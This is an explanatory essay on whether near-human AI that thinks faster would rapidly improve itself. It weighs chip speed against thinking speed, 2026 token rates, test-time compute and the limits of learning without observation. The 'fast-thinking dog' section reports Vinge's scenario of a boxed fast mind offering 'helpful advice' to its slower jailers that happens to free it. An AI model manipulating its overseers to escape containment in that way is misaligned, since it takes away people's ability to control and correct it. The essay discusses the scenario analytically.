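# Recursive self-improvement after near-human AI: does faster thinking yield more knowledge?

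## What is supposed to happen once AI reaches human level?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, and the idea has since come with a prediction that machines will become far more able than any human soon after they can do what a capable human researcher does. Much of the argument for this prediction is about speed. Electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells fire, so a machine with human abilities might do a year's worth of thinking about how to design its successor in an hour or less. Sceptics answer that a faster mind does not necessarily learn more, since knowledge also requires experience and experiments. Some also doubt that a mind running so much faster than its surroundings would keep working at all.

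### What the terms mean

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways. In the loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this could include almost every technology in history, such as hammers, which smiths use to make better hammers. In the strictest sense, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, define the term this way in their 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Other writers mean that progress in AI speeds up because AI contributes to it, whether or not people still do part of the work.

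Whether self-improvement has already begun depends on how it is defined. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. That counts as self-improvement under the loosest definition but, as the essay says, not under the strictest. If the definition requires acceleration, the figure can't settle the question, because it measures how much of the code Claude wrote rather than how fast progress is.

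A workable definition of recursive self-improvement sits between the extremes, allowing people to take part but requiring the gains from one round to carry over to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this carry-over as the defining feature, and adds that no single program has to rewrite its own code, since AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres can form the loop together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term in the 2000s, used it in a similar way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to improvement at some task. A model that becomes better at finding cheaper ways to train models fits this definition, while one that becomes better at translating poetry does not, because its successor gains nothing from that.

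Two further terms describe what such a loop might lead to. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or computing. An intelligence explosion, in the ordinary sense, is self-improvement that carries machines far past human ability in a short time. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the term for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, which happens in certain equations but which no one expects to observe in reality.

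Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the prediction that AI will soon do all of AI research from the prediction that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The first could come true without the second. Davidson, who studies the dynamics of AI progress, expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster, even if it never accelerates after that.

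"Human level" is ambiguous too. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and note that the first system to do so would already be superhuman at many of them. This standard is too low in one respect for studying self-improvement, because the median person cannot do AI research, and a machine with the same limitation would contribute little to improving AI. Here, near-human AI therefore means AI that does most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people.

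The effect of human-level AI also depends on its price. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes a machine that can match a person at any price from one that can do so for what a person costs. If a day of machine research cost a million dollars, laboratories would keep hiring people, and human-level AI would change the pace of research very little.

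For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Near-human AI would be far below that level, and the dispute is over how long it would take to get there.

### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine could surpass a person in three quite different ways. It could do the same thinking in less time. It could exist in many copies that work side by side. Or it could think better, and solve problems that people cannot solve in practice however long they try. Bostrom's book calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, offers a homely version: one baker bakes a cake faster, another bakes more cakes, a third bakes better cakes. (The guide itself doubts that the comparison quite fits collectives, since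 a group is partly just a means of being faster or better.)

Speed and numbers are easy to confuse because ten copies of a mind do the same total amount of thinking as one mind running ten times as fast. In the guide's example, a person searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help when a job splits into parts, but they lose time communicating. A long argument, where each step depends on the one before, needs serial speed, meaning how fast a single chain of thought runs. A group has an advantage if its members know different things, though a fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

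Genewein and colleagues note that a computer can duplicate a program's memory along with its code, so each copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned. Similarly, Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that once one AI has become a leading expert in a field, others can load its program or its learned connection strengths and reach the same level without repeating the training. Human experts cannot copy their skills to colleagues this way.

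Better thinking is the hardest of the three to define. It is usually compared to the gap between people and other animals, but nobody has a unit for it, so it is not obvious what "ten times better" would mean. In the same paper, Bostrom calls a mind with human abilities at much higher speed a "weak" superintelligence, and one that is also functionally superior a "strong" one. The weak kind is easier to imagine because it requires only faster hardware.

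Bostrom also argues in the later book that any of the three could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could use its time to design a better one, and so could a large enough population of copies. The whole prediction depends on turning speed or numbers into better minds, and most objections to it are doubts about how well that would work.

### Subjective time

The speed factor is how many times faster a machine does a piece of thinking than a person would. Subjective time, or how much thinking fits into a period, is clock time multiplied by the speed factor. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a speed factor of one million, a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds.

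In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2006) applies the same arithmetic to a weekend. Kuipers imagines a laboratory whose staff finish a human-level AI around noon on a Friday, then go off to celebrate and leave the computers on. When they return 72 hours later, the AI has had more than 8,200 subjective years to work out what to do next.

"Subjective" time measures an amount of thinking and does not imply that the machine feels time pass, or feels anything. The speed factor applies only inside the machine, so at a factor of one million, an experiment that takes an hour by the clock lasts about 114 subjective years. Kuipers assumes the factor of a million, taking it from the low end of a rough comparison between electronics and the brain, not from a measurement of any AI system.

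### The chain of inference

The core of the argument, as Bostrom's 1998 paper states it, is that once AI reaches human level, AIs help build better AIs, which in turn help build even better ones. The version that relies on speed has five steps.

1. People build near-human AI, which can do AI research about as well as skilled researchers.
2. The AI runs many times faster than a person, so that years of research thinking fit into weeks or days.
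3. The extra thinking yields extra knowledge, in particular about how to build AI.
4. That knowledge goes into a more capable AI.
5. The new AI does the research in its turn, and each round brings the next one on at least as quickly as the last.

Bostrom described how faster hardware alone could produce the second step. Suppose the software stays the same and the AI learns no new skills. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, as it roughly did in the 1990s, the AI will think twice as fast after the first doubling, and a few more will make it a weak superintelligence. This requires chip makers to keep improving processors, but no research by the AI.

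The steps depend on each other less than they appear to in a numbered list. Running more copies of an AI can substitute for running it faster wherever the work can be divided. The fourth step also relies on an unstated assumption about what "more capable" means. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A loop could quickly improve the narrow capabilities and produce a system that is superb at improving AI but not much better at anything else.

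The prediction also needs the return on each round of improvement to be large and to stay large. Hardly anyone denies that more thinking yields some knowledge, or that some knowledge yields somewhat better AI. If these effects are weak, AI would still progress, but not explosively.

### Where the objections bear

One objection accepts that the machine is fast but questions whether speed can make up for limited ability. A mediocre researcher with a thousand years may produce a thousand years of mediocre research, and some problems may require a kind of thinking that no amount of time can replace. If so, the link between the second and third steps of the chain is weaker. Advocates answer that a researcher good enough to do AI research at all can use the time to design something better than itself. Bostrom assumes that speed can be converted into ability in this way.

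Another objection is that thinking does not supply evidence. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that a mind that only thinks soon runs out of questions it can settle by thinking, and must then wait for evidence from the world as people do. Companies that build AI concede part of this. Anthropic, for example, accepts that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. It is less clear whether the need for evidence would stop self-improvement, because the experiments that AI research needs are mostly run on computers. They take hours or weeks rather than decades, though they use chips and electricity. The objection applies to the third step, and it could be strong in medicine but weaker in AI research.

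Kuipers argues that a machine left alone for 8,200 subjective years would more than likely go insane from boredom, and for that reason does not worry much about the scenario. The second step would then fail because the mind could not use the time, even though the hardware was fast enough. Unlike the other objections, this one assumes that a human-level AI would share the human need for stimulation and company. Kuipers also allows that the machine might find interests that run at electronic speed and create others like itself to talk to, in which case by Monday it would be "somewhere unimaginable to us".

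The last of the four objections is that each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, as easy ideas run out, so the loop can fade even though every AI in it is better than its predecessor. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as computing for experiments, limits the loop.

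This objection is the most general, since it would stand even if fast machines stayed sane and learned a great deal by thinking. It also makes human level less important as a threshold. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplifying progress starts when the extra research productivity from each improvement outweighs the rising difficulty of the next, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. That could happen while AI is still only an assistant, or it might not happen even after AI has overtaken every human researcher.

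### Why the question is now practical

The first step of the chain, a supposition in 1998, is partly true by late 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The models are less reliable at open-ended work. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

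## How much faster could a machine think, and would speed alone make it smarter?

The usual argument that a machine could think far faster than a person compares the speeds of their parts. A nerve cell rarely fires more than about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer chip's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, ten million times faster. Kuipers's factor of a million, which fits more than 8,200 years of thinking into a long weekend, comes from a comparison like this. The figures are roughly right, but they compare the smallest event in a brain with the smallest event in a chip, and a thought takes a great many such events in either one.

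### Why chip speed is not thinking speed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of stored numbers called weights. The layers have to run in order, and the model has to choose each token before it can choose the next.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the time when the H100 was Nvidia's latest chip for AI, adds up the delays for an earlier chip, the A100. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but reading from the chip's quickest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next quickest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two tables of any size takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. If a model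 has 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, then

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token,

which gives 50 tokens a second.

In those 20 milliseconds the chip's clock ticks 28 million times, while a nerve cell firing 200 times a second fires four times. A person can answer a simple question in about a second, which is time for at most a couple of hundred firings in a row. The brain can answer in so few steps because it uses billions of cells at once. The chip's steps are far quicker, but a model needs a vast number of them for every word.

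The post's stronger conclusion is that today's models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That conclusion rests on a comparison of raw capacity. By one estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the same as an H100, and a language model needs between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. A brain that could run a language model would therefore write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But brains can't run language models, and nobody can use all that capacity to write a single memo. For research, the relevant comparison is how soon a person and a machine each finish the same piece of work. If that work is writing, even 50 tokens a second is much faster than any typist.

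In the discussion below the post, an engineer who works on AI chips argues that a factor of a million is physically possible. Present chips reuse the same circuits for one part of a model after another. The engineer estimates that a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the model could run one to two million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, it would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. The post's author replies that signals need time to cross so much silicon even at the speed of light, and that later layers would still have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer doesn't expect anyone to build the machine, because slower chips that share their circuits bring in more revenue from the same silicon and electricity.

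### The fastest models of 2026

Serial speed has risen a good deal since that estimate. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. The service uses chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, attributes the gain to how the chips move data. An ordinary AI chip has to fetch a large model's weights from separate memory repeatedly as it generates tokens. Each Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, so the weights can stay next to the circuits that use them.

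The same chips run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). More conventional chips are getting faster too. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, generates tokens up to eight times faster on Nvidia's Blackwell processors in its Ultrafast mode than in its standard one. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI serves GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, at over 1,200 tokens a second, and that the startup Taalas runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 by building it directly into hardware.

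A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 1,000 tokens a second is 750 words a second, or 45,000 a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so the model produces language about 300 times as fast. The table applies the same conversion to the other speeds.

| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the A100 | 50 | 2,250 | 15 |
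| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 | 290 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 54,000 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas hardware | 17,000 | 765,000 | 5,100 |

These are the fastest services, and most users get much slower ones. If 750 tokens a second is 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second. VentureBeat puts Cerebras at 23 times the speed of the median provider of Kimi K2.6, so the median is about 43. Both are close to the post's calculation of 50 for a much older chip.

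A model that produces words 300 times as fast as a person doesn't necessarily think 300 times as fast, because a token doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of thought. A chess player can see at a glance that the queen is in danger without putting anything into words, whereas a model may write several hundred tokens of reasoning to notice the same thing. But a model can produce in seconds a competent summary that would take a person all morning. The speed factor differs from task to task, and the only way to find it is to time people and models on the same work.

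Timing whole tasks also brings in everything that does not speed up. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its Ultrafast version on GDPval, a collection of tasks from paid office and professional work. Tokens came up to 14 times faster, but as Er reports, the tasks finished only 5.6 times sooner. A short calculation shows what this implies. Let *f* be the share of the original time that went on generating tokens, and suppose that this share really did shrink by a factor of 14 while the rest stayed as it was. Then

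(1 − *f*) + *f*/14 = 1/5.6,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.88. The other 12% presumably went on such things as running programs and opening files. With infinitely fast token generation, that 12% would remain, and the tasks would finish about 8.7 times sooner than at standard speed. So even in office work on a computer, with no laboratory or customer to wait for, a thousandfold faster model would not get a thousandfold more done unless its tools became faster as well.

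### What speed costs

Speed also trades off against the number of users a chip can serve at once. While a chip spends its 20 milliseconds on one user's next token, it can work on tokens for many others. An operator gets more total output by filling the chip with requests, but has to give up some of that sharing to run a single stream as fast as possible.

OpenAI charges more for faster output. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for the Batch and Flex services and $100 for Fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster than the standard service. Suppose a research problem takes a million tokens of reasoning and the standard speed is 50 tokens a second. At Astra's prices, the standard service would finish in about five and a half hours for $50, and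 a service 2.5 times faster would finish in a little over two hours for $100. The same $100 would buy four million tokens at the Batch or Flex rate, which is better value only if the problem can be split into parts.

A builder can also get more speed by settling for a less capable model, since a model with fewer layers finishes each token sooner but usually gives worse answers. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B on its dedicated chip writes about 300 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed. But it is a much weaker model, and it isn't obvious that any amount of extra writing would make up the difference.

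### The fast-thinking dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). While discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find "helpful advice" to offer that happened to set them free. Vinge called this speed advantage "weak superhumanity", which corresponds to Bostrom's "weak" superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than speed, and Vinge illustrated the difference by asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

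Vinge's point was that people speculating about superintelligence had mostly imagined the weak kind, and that the strong kind would be a better guide to the future. He was not arguing against runaway progress, and the same essay predicts superhuman intelligence by 2030. He also allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast.

Some advocates of a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, had argued that silicon is much faster than the brain and that its lead doubles every two years or so. Walsh, an AI researcher, objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on many things besides the speed of thought, including years of experience and training, and a higher clock speed may not provide a shortcut around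 them. The paper raises this and other objections to runaway growth, but Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has done the experiment. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and better teaching methods and longer training have helped people with severe learning disabilities learn skills that others thought were beyond them. Given thousands of years of training, a dog might play a decent game of chess. Some object that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, but Yampolskiy answers that some people who are missing much of their brain have near-normal abilities, which suggests that brain tissue is quite general. He adds that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise speech as someone talks, but a 286 that ran fast enough could do it.

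The reply is right that the dog is an intuition and not a finding, but it has a weakness as a defence of speed. Someone who already plays chess spends thousands of years teaching Yampolskiy's dog, so what the dog gains comes from the lessons as much as from the time. An AI trying to design something better than any existing AI has no teacher who has done it before. The 286 has similar help, because a programmer has to write the speech-recognition software first, and the processor's speed only affects whether that software keeps up with the speaker.

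Yampolskiy also points out that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true, and it shows how much the meaning of "smarter" depends on the test. Speed counts as ability on problems that a person could solve with enough time, at least to someone waiting for the answer, but it doesn't help with problems that the person would never solve. Yampolskiy's earlier work, which the reply quotes, does not count simply adding memory or a faster processor as recursive self-improvement.

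### Are human researchers above the line?

The dog example shows at most that some minds gain little from extra time. Near-human AI, by definition, can already do AI research. To cast doubt on the prediction, a sceptic needs to show that extra time would help human researchers just as little with the next step, so that a thousand years of human thinking would not produce superhuman insight.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, takes up this version of the question. Hall first estimates how long some familiar tasks would take a human-level mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person:

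- one second to read and fully understand a typical book;
- 10 minutes for a college course, homework included;
- two or three hours to research and write a book;
- about two weeks for all the intellectual work of a human lifetime.

Multiplying these times by a thousand gives their human equivalents. The course becomes 167 hours of study, writing the book becomes 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or a year or more of full-time work, and two weeks become 38 years. These figures are sensible, except that one second is too short for reading a book. It is equivalent to less than 17 minutes for a human, and most people need several hours, so 20 seconds would be more realistic. Hall's timing is also optimistic. He expected Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, to provide the thousandfold speed within ten years of the first human-level AI, which requires a doubling every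 year. With the eighteen-month doubling that Bostrom used, ten years would yield a factor of about a hundred.

Hall admits that it is hard not to call such a mind more powerful than a human one, but tries to separate its speed from any limit on what it can learn. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but "will never create even a chimp-level AI", however long they work on it, and people may have a limit too. Hall uses "universality" to mean a level of ability above which a mind can keep improving itself without limit, and asks whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

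If they have, a slow mind could eventually learn whatever a fast one can, just as a small animal could eat the same food as a large one given enough time. Hall's best evidence that the level exists is the scientific community. Any one scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, and many reach a point in some subject that they can't get past. The community as a whole has kept going, and has learned to handle ideas, such as the theory of computation, that are quite foreign to anything humans evolved to think about. Whoever can build one human-level machine can build a community of them, so human level would be enough.

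Speed alone might not make a single mind smarter. Hall suspects that the average person falls just short of universality, and suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. These numbers are rough, since 140 is meant to be what a research scientist needs and Hall concedes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. The idea that speed may not be enough is easier to defend, because many able scientists have spent decades on the wrong approach. Hall gives the example of continental drift, which Alfred Wegener had to propose against the orthodoxy of a whole field. A mind with unlimited time could still become set in its ways and stay that way, whereas a community contains people with different leanings, some of which may happen to suit the problem.

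For this reason Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared, since it would need AIs as able as research scientists, and a community of them. Near-human AI meets part of this condition more easily than Hall supposed, because programs are easy to copy. But copies of one model have had the same training and are likely to share blind spots, so a million of them might be more like one scientist working for a million years than a community of a million scientists.

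### A speed explosion without an intelligence explosion

Advocates sometimes describe runaway progress in a way that involves only speed. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as good as human researchers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

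2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings of speed would fit into four years, though, as Hutter says, physics would stop this well before speed became infinite. The sum also contains no term for intelligence, so every AI researcher could have the same abilities at the end of the four years as on the first day.

Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence, calls this a speed explosion, meaning a rapid increase in computing resources. In an intelligence explosion, the minds become more intelligent. To separate the two, Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world and asks what happens as its computers get faster.

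If the minds and their simulated world speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. They would think the people outside slower, "but not dumber". The people outside would see the simulated society speed up. For a while they could record what happened inside and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only crude statistical properties, and the society might look like noise to them, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Hutter concludes that there may be no vantage point from which anyone could observe an intelligence explosion.

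The added computing could instead run more minds at the same speed. No individual would become more intelligent, but the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter, however, sees no clear evidence that larger groups make more intelligent decisions.

An AI working on real problems differs from either society because it speeds up while much of its environment does not. Hutter expects some gain in intelligence in this case. The world seems slower to the AI, so it has more time to think about each observation. Its decisions should be better reasoned, though it has less information to base them on per unit of its own time. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Sandberg (2018) has a similar worry. Speed brings higher productivity and earlier results, but fast decisions may be no better than slow ones if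 they rest on little data.

Speed is therefore only a partial substitute for intelligence. Hutter remarks that people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster. So nature's large differences in intelligence came about in some other way, though this doesn't rule out speed closing such a gap, since nobody has run a dog's mind at high speed. Whether anyone could observe an intelligence explosion matters less in practice than Hutter's treatment suggests, because people outside the fast society could judge it by what it produced, such as a cure or a better chip, without following the conversations inside.

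### When does longer thinking replace a better model?

Faster hardware does not by itself change an answer. When Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster, the quality of its work on GDPval stayed the same, as expected, because the same model was doing the same calculations. A fast machine gives better answers only if it uses the time it saves to think further. The dispute about dogs therefore has a measurable counterpart in test-time compute, the amount of computing a trained model uses on a problem. Users can already adjust this amount. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has five settings for reasoning effort, from "low" to "max".

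The simplest way to use more of it is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63%, and three hundred raise it to 95%. With enough computing, this weak model matches one that nearly always succeeds the first time. If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, a hundred attempts give a chance of only one in ten thousand, and if *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help. For the dog at the chessboard, *p* may be zero, or so small that a thousand years are not enough. Real attempts are also less independent than these calculations assume, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

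The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a right answer, so someone has to be able to pick that answer out. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that must pass a set of tests, or a proof that software can check. Without such a check, a common method is to take the most frequent answer, which can be less accurate than making a single attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. The most frequent answer in a thousand attempts is then almost certainly wrong, and adding more attempts makes a wrong result even more likely.

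In chess, more time did substitute for a better machine. In 1997 Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, played at about the strength of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A commenter on the clock-speed post recalls that good chess programs on ordinary computers could reach the same standard if they had orders of magnitude more time per move than the human players. Chess suits this substitution well because the rules are fixed and the program has complete information about the board, so it can always use more time to look further ahead.

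According to Hutter, many AI algorithms give better results the longer they run, and on well-defined search and planning problems some would reach the best possible answer with unlimited computing power. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they tend to level off below it. Very simple tasks also limit how much extra speed can help. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than the perfect strategy, which is easy to learn, so a speed explosion in a world consisting only of that game would make no one smarter. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching to the end of the game would take more computing power than anyone could assemble, so there is always room to improve.

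Early attempts at self-improving software levelled off in much the same way. Hall recounts that the best known of them, Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stalled. He attributes this to the number of possible next steps, which grows as a program builds more complicated structures, so a search that found good ideas quickly among simple structures stops working well among complicated ones. Running such a program a thousand times faster would let it get a little further, but it would still level off.

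OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results for two models on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models carry out tasks by operating ordinary computer software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes. The better model scored higher in little more than half the time, as we would expect from Walsh and Vinge. But these results cover only one running time for each model. To tell how far time can replace ability, we would also need the older model's scores at longer times, such as 150 and 300 minutes. With more time, it might have caught up with Astra or stopped at 66%.

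Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much thinking a model has done. In another of Cerebras's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of doctoral-level problems, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long, to reach comparable accuracy. But by Er's figures, Fable 5 produces tokens eleven times more slowly, so it probably wrote fewer of them and may well have done less thinking, even though it took longer.

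A curve can also flatten because the score is near its maximum, even if more thinking would still help on harder problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so more thinking can add at most two points there.

Some problems in AI research have solutions that are quick to check, and others don't. A machine can check in moments whether new code runs faster than the old code, so a mediocre but very fast researcher could get a long way by making thousands of attempts. There is no such check for whether a line of research is worth a year's effort. A fast mind can produce a thousand proposals in an afternoon, but it is no better off than with one unless it can tell which are good.

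## What can be learned by thinking, without new observations?

How much a fast mind with excellent judgement could learn without new observations depends on the kind of knowledge it is after, as the history of astronomy shows. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about twenty years measuring the positions of the planets by eye. After Tycho died in 1601, Johannes Kepler worked through the existing measurements of Mars and found that the planet moves in an ellipse. Isaac Newton later used only mathematics to prove from his assumptions that a planet moves in an ellipse if the sun's pull on it weakens with the square of the distance. But neither Kepler nor Newton could have found the moons of Jupiter in Tycho's tables, because Tycho had no telescope and never recorded them.

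Knowledge can be a consequence of what one already knows, a pattern in data one already has, or a fact that those data do not settle. Thinking is enough to work out consequences, at least in principle. It can also find patterns, but only those that the data contain. It can produce good guesses about unsettled facts and suggest where to look, but settling them requires new observations. Kelly's charge of thinkism applies mainly to unsettled facts and much less to consequences and patterns.

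### Why computing alone can teach something

Most people who can multiply can't say offhand whether 8051 is prime, although finding out takes only arithmetic. One way is to divide it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. So 8051 is not prime, and whoever does the divisions learns this without making any new observations.

Information theory seems to rule this out. Claude Shannon, who founded the subject in 1948, measured information by how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. A number has only one set of prime factors, so someone who knows the number has, in Shannon's sense, no uncertainty left about them:

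*H*(factors | number) = 0.

Under a related theorem, the data processing inequality, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it holds about anything else. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in an output by the length of the shortest program that produces it, leads to much the same conclusion. Factoring 8051 adds very little information by this measure, because a very short program can find the factors.

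*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to both measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so sees every consequence of a fact along with the fact. One of its examples is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible secret number, so for that observer the long string contains no more information than the short number. An observer with limited computing power can't tell the string from random digits, and much of cryptography relies on this. How much information something contains therefore depends partly on how much computing power the observer has.

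Their own measure, epiplexity, builds in that limit. Take all the programs that can predict a set of data *X* within a fixed amount of computing. For each program *P*, add its length to the average number of bits it takes to write down the data with the program's help:

|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)].

The program with the smallest total is the best summary that this observer has the computing power to use. Its length, called the epiplexity, measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data, and the other term measures what still looks random. Photographs of animals have a lot of structure. Shuffling their pixels makes them much harder to predict but leaves almost nothing to learn.

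This explains how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could become superhuman by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game and no human games to study. The rules are short, but the trained network is large, and it would be odd to say that it had learned nothing. Finzi and colleagues also discuss Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. These rules produce "gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid. An observer with limited computing power can use the idea of a glider to predict what will happen with far less work than calculating every square. An observer with unlimited computing power has no use for the idea, because it can just do the full calculation.

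In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes how people learn without new observations by explaining things to themselves, imagining what would happen, drawing analogies and reasoning. Lombrozo argues that they need to do this because a mind with limited resources can't keep every implication of its knowledge ready, and has to work them out as needed.

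New knowledge gained this way isn't necessarily useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure helps with any particular task. A machine could factorise numbers for a subjective century and produce millions of true statements that don't help design a better machine.

Testing a new AI training method often requires no new observations of the world. A training run is a calculation, often on data that the laboratory already has, so its result follows from the method, the data and the code, just as the factors 83 and 97 follow from 8051, though it takes far more computation to work out. An AI cut off from the world could therefore do a good deal of AI research if it had enough chips. It would usually still have to do the training runs, because it couldn't work out their results just by thinking about them.

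### What AI worked out in 2026

Mathematics is the most favourable case for learning by thinking, since its theorems follow from axioms and a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

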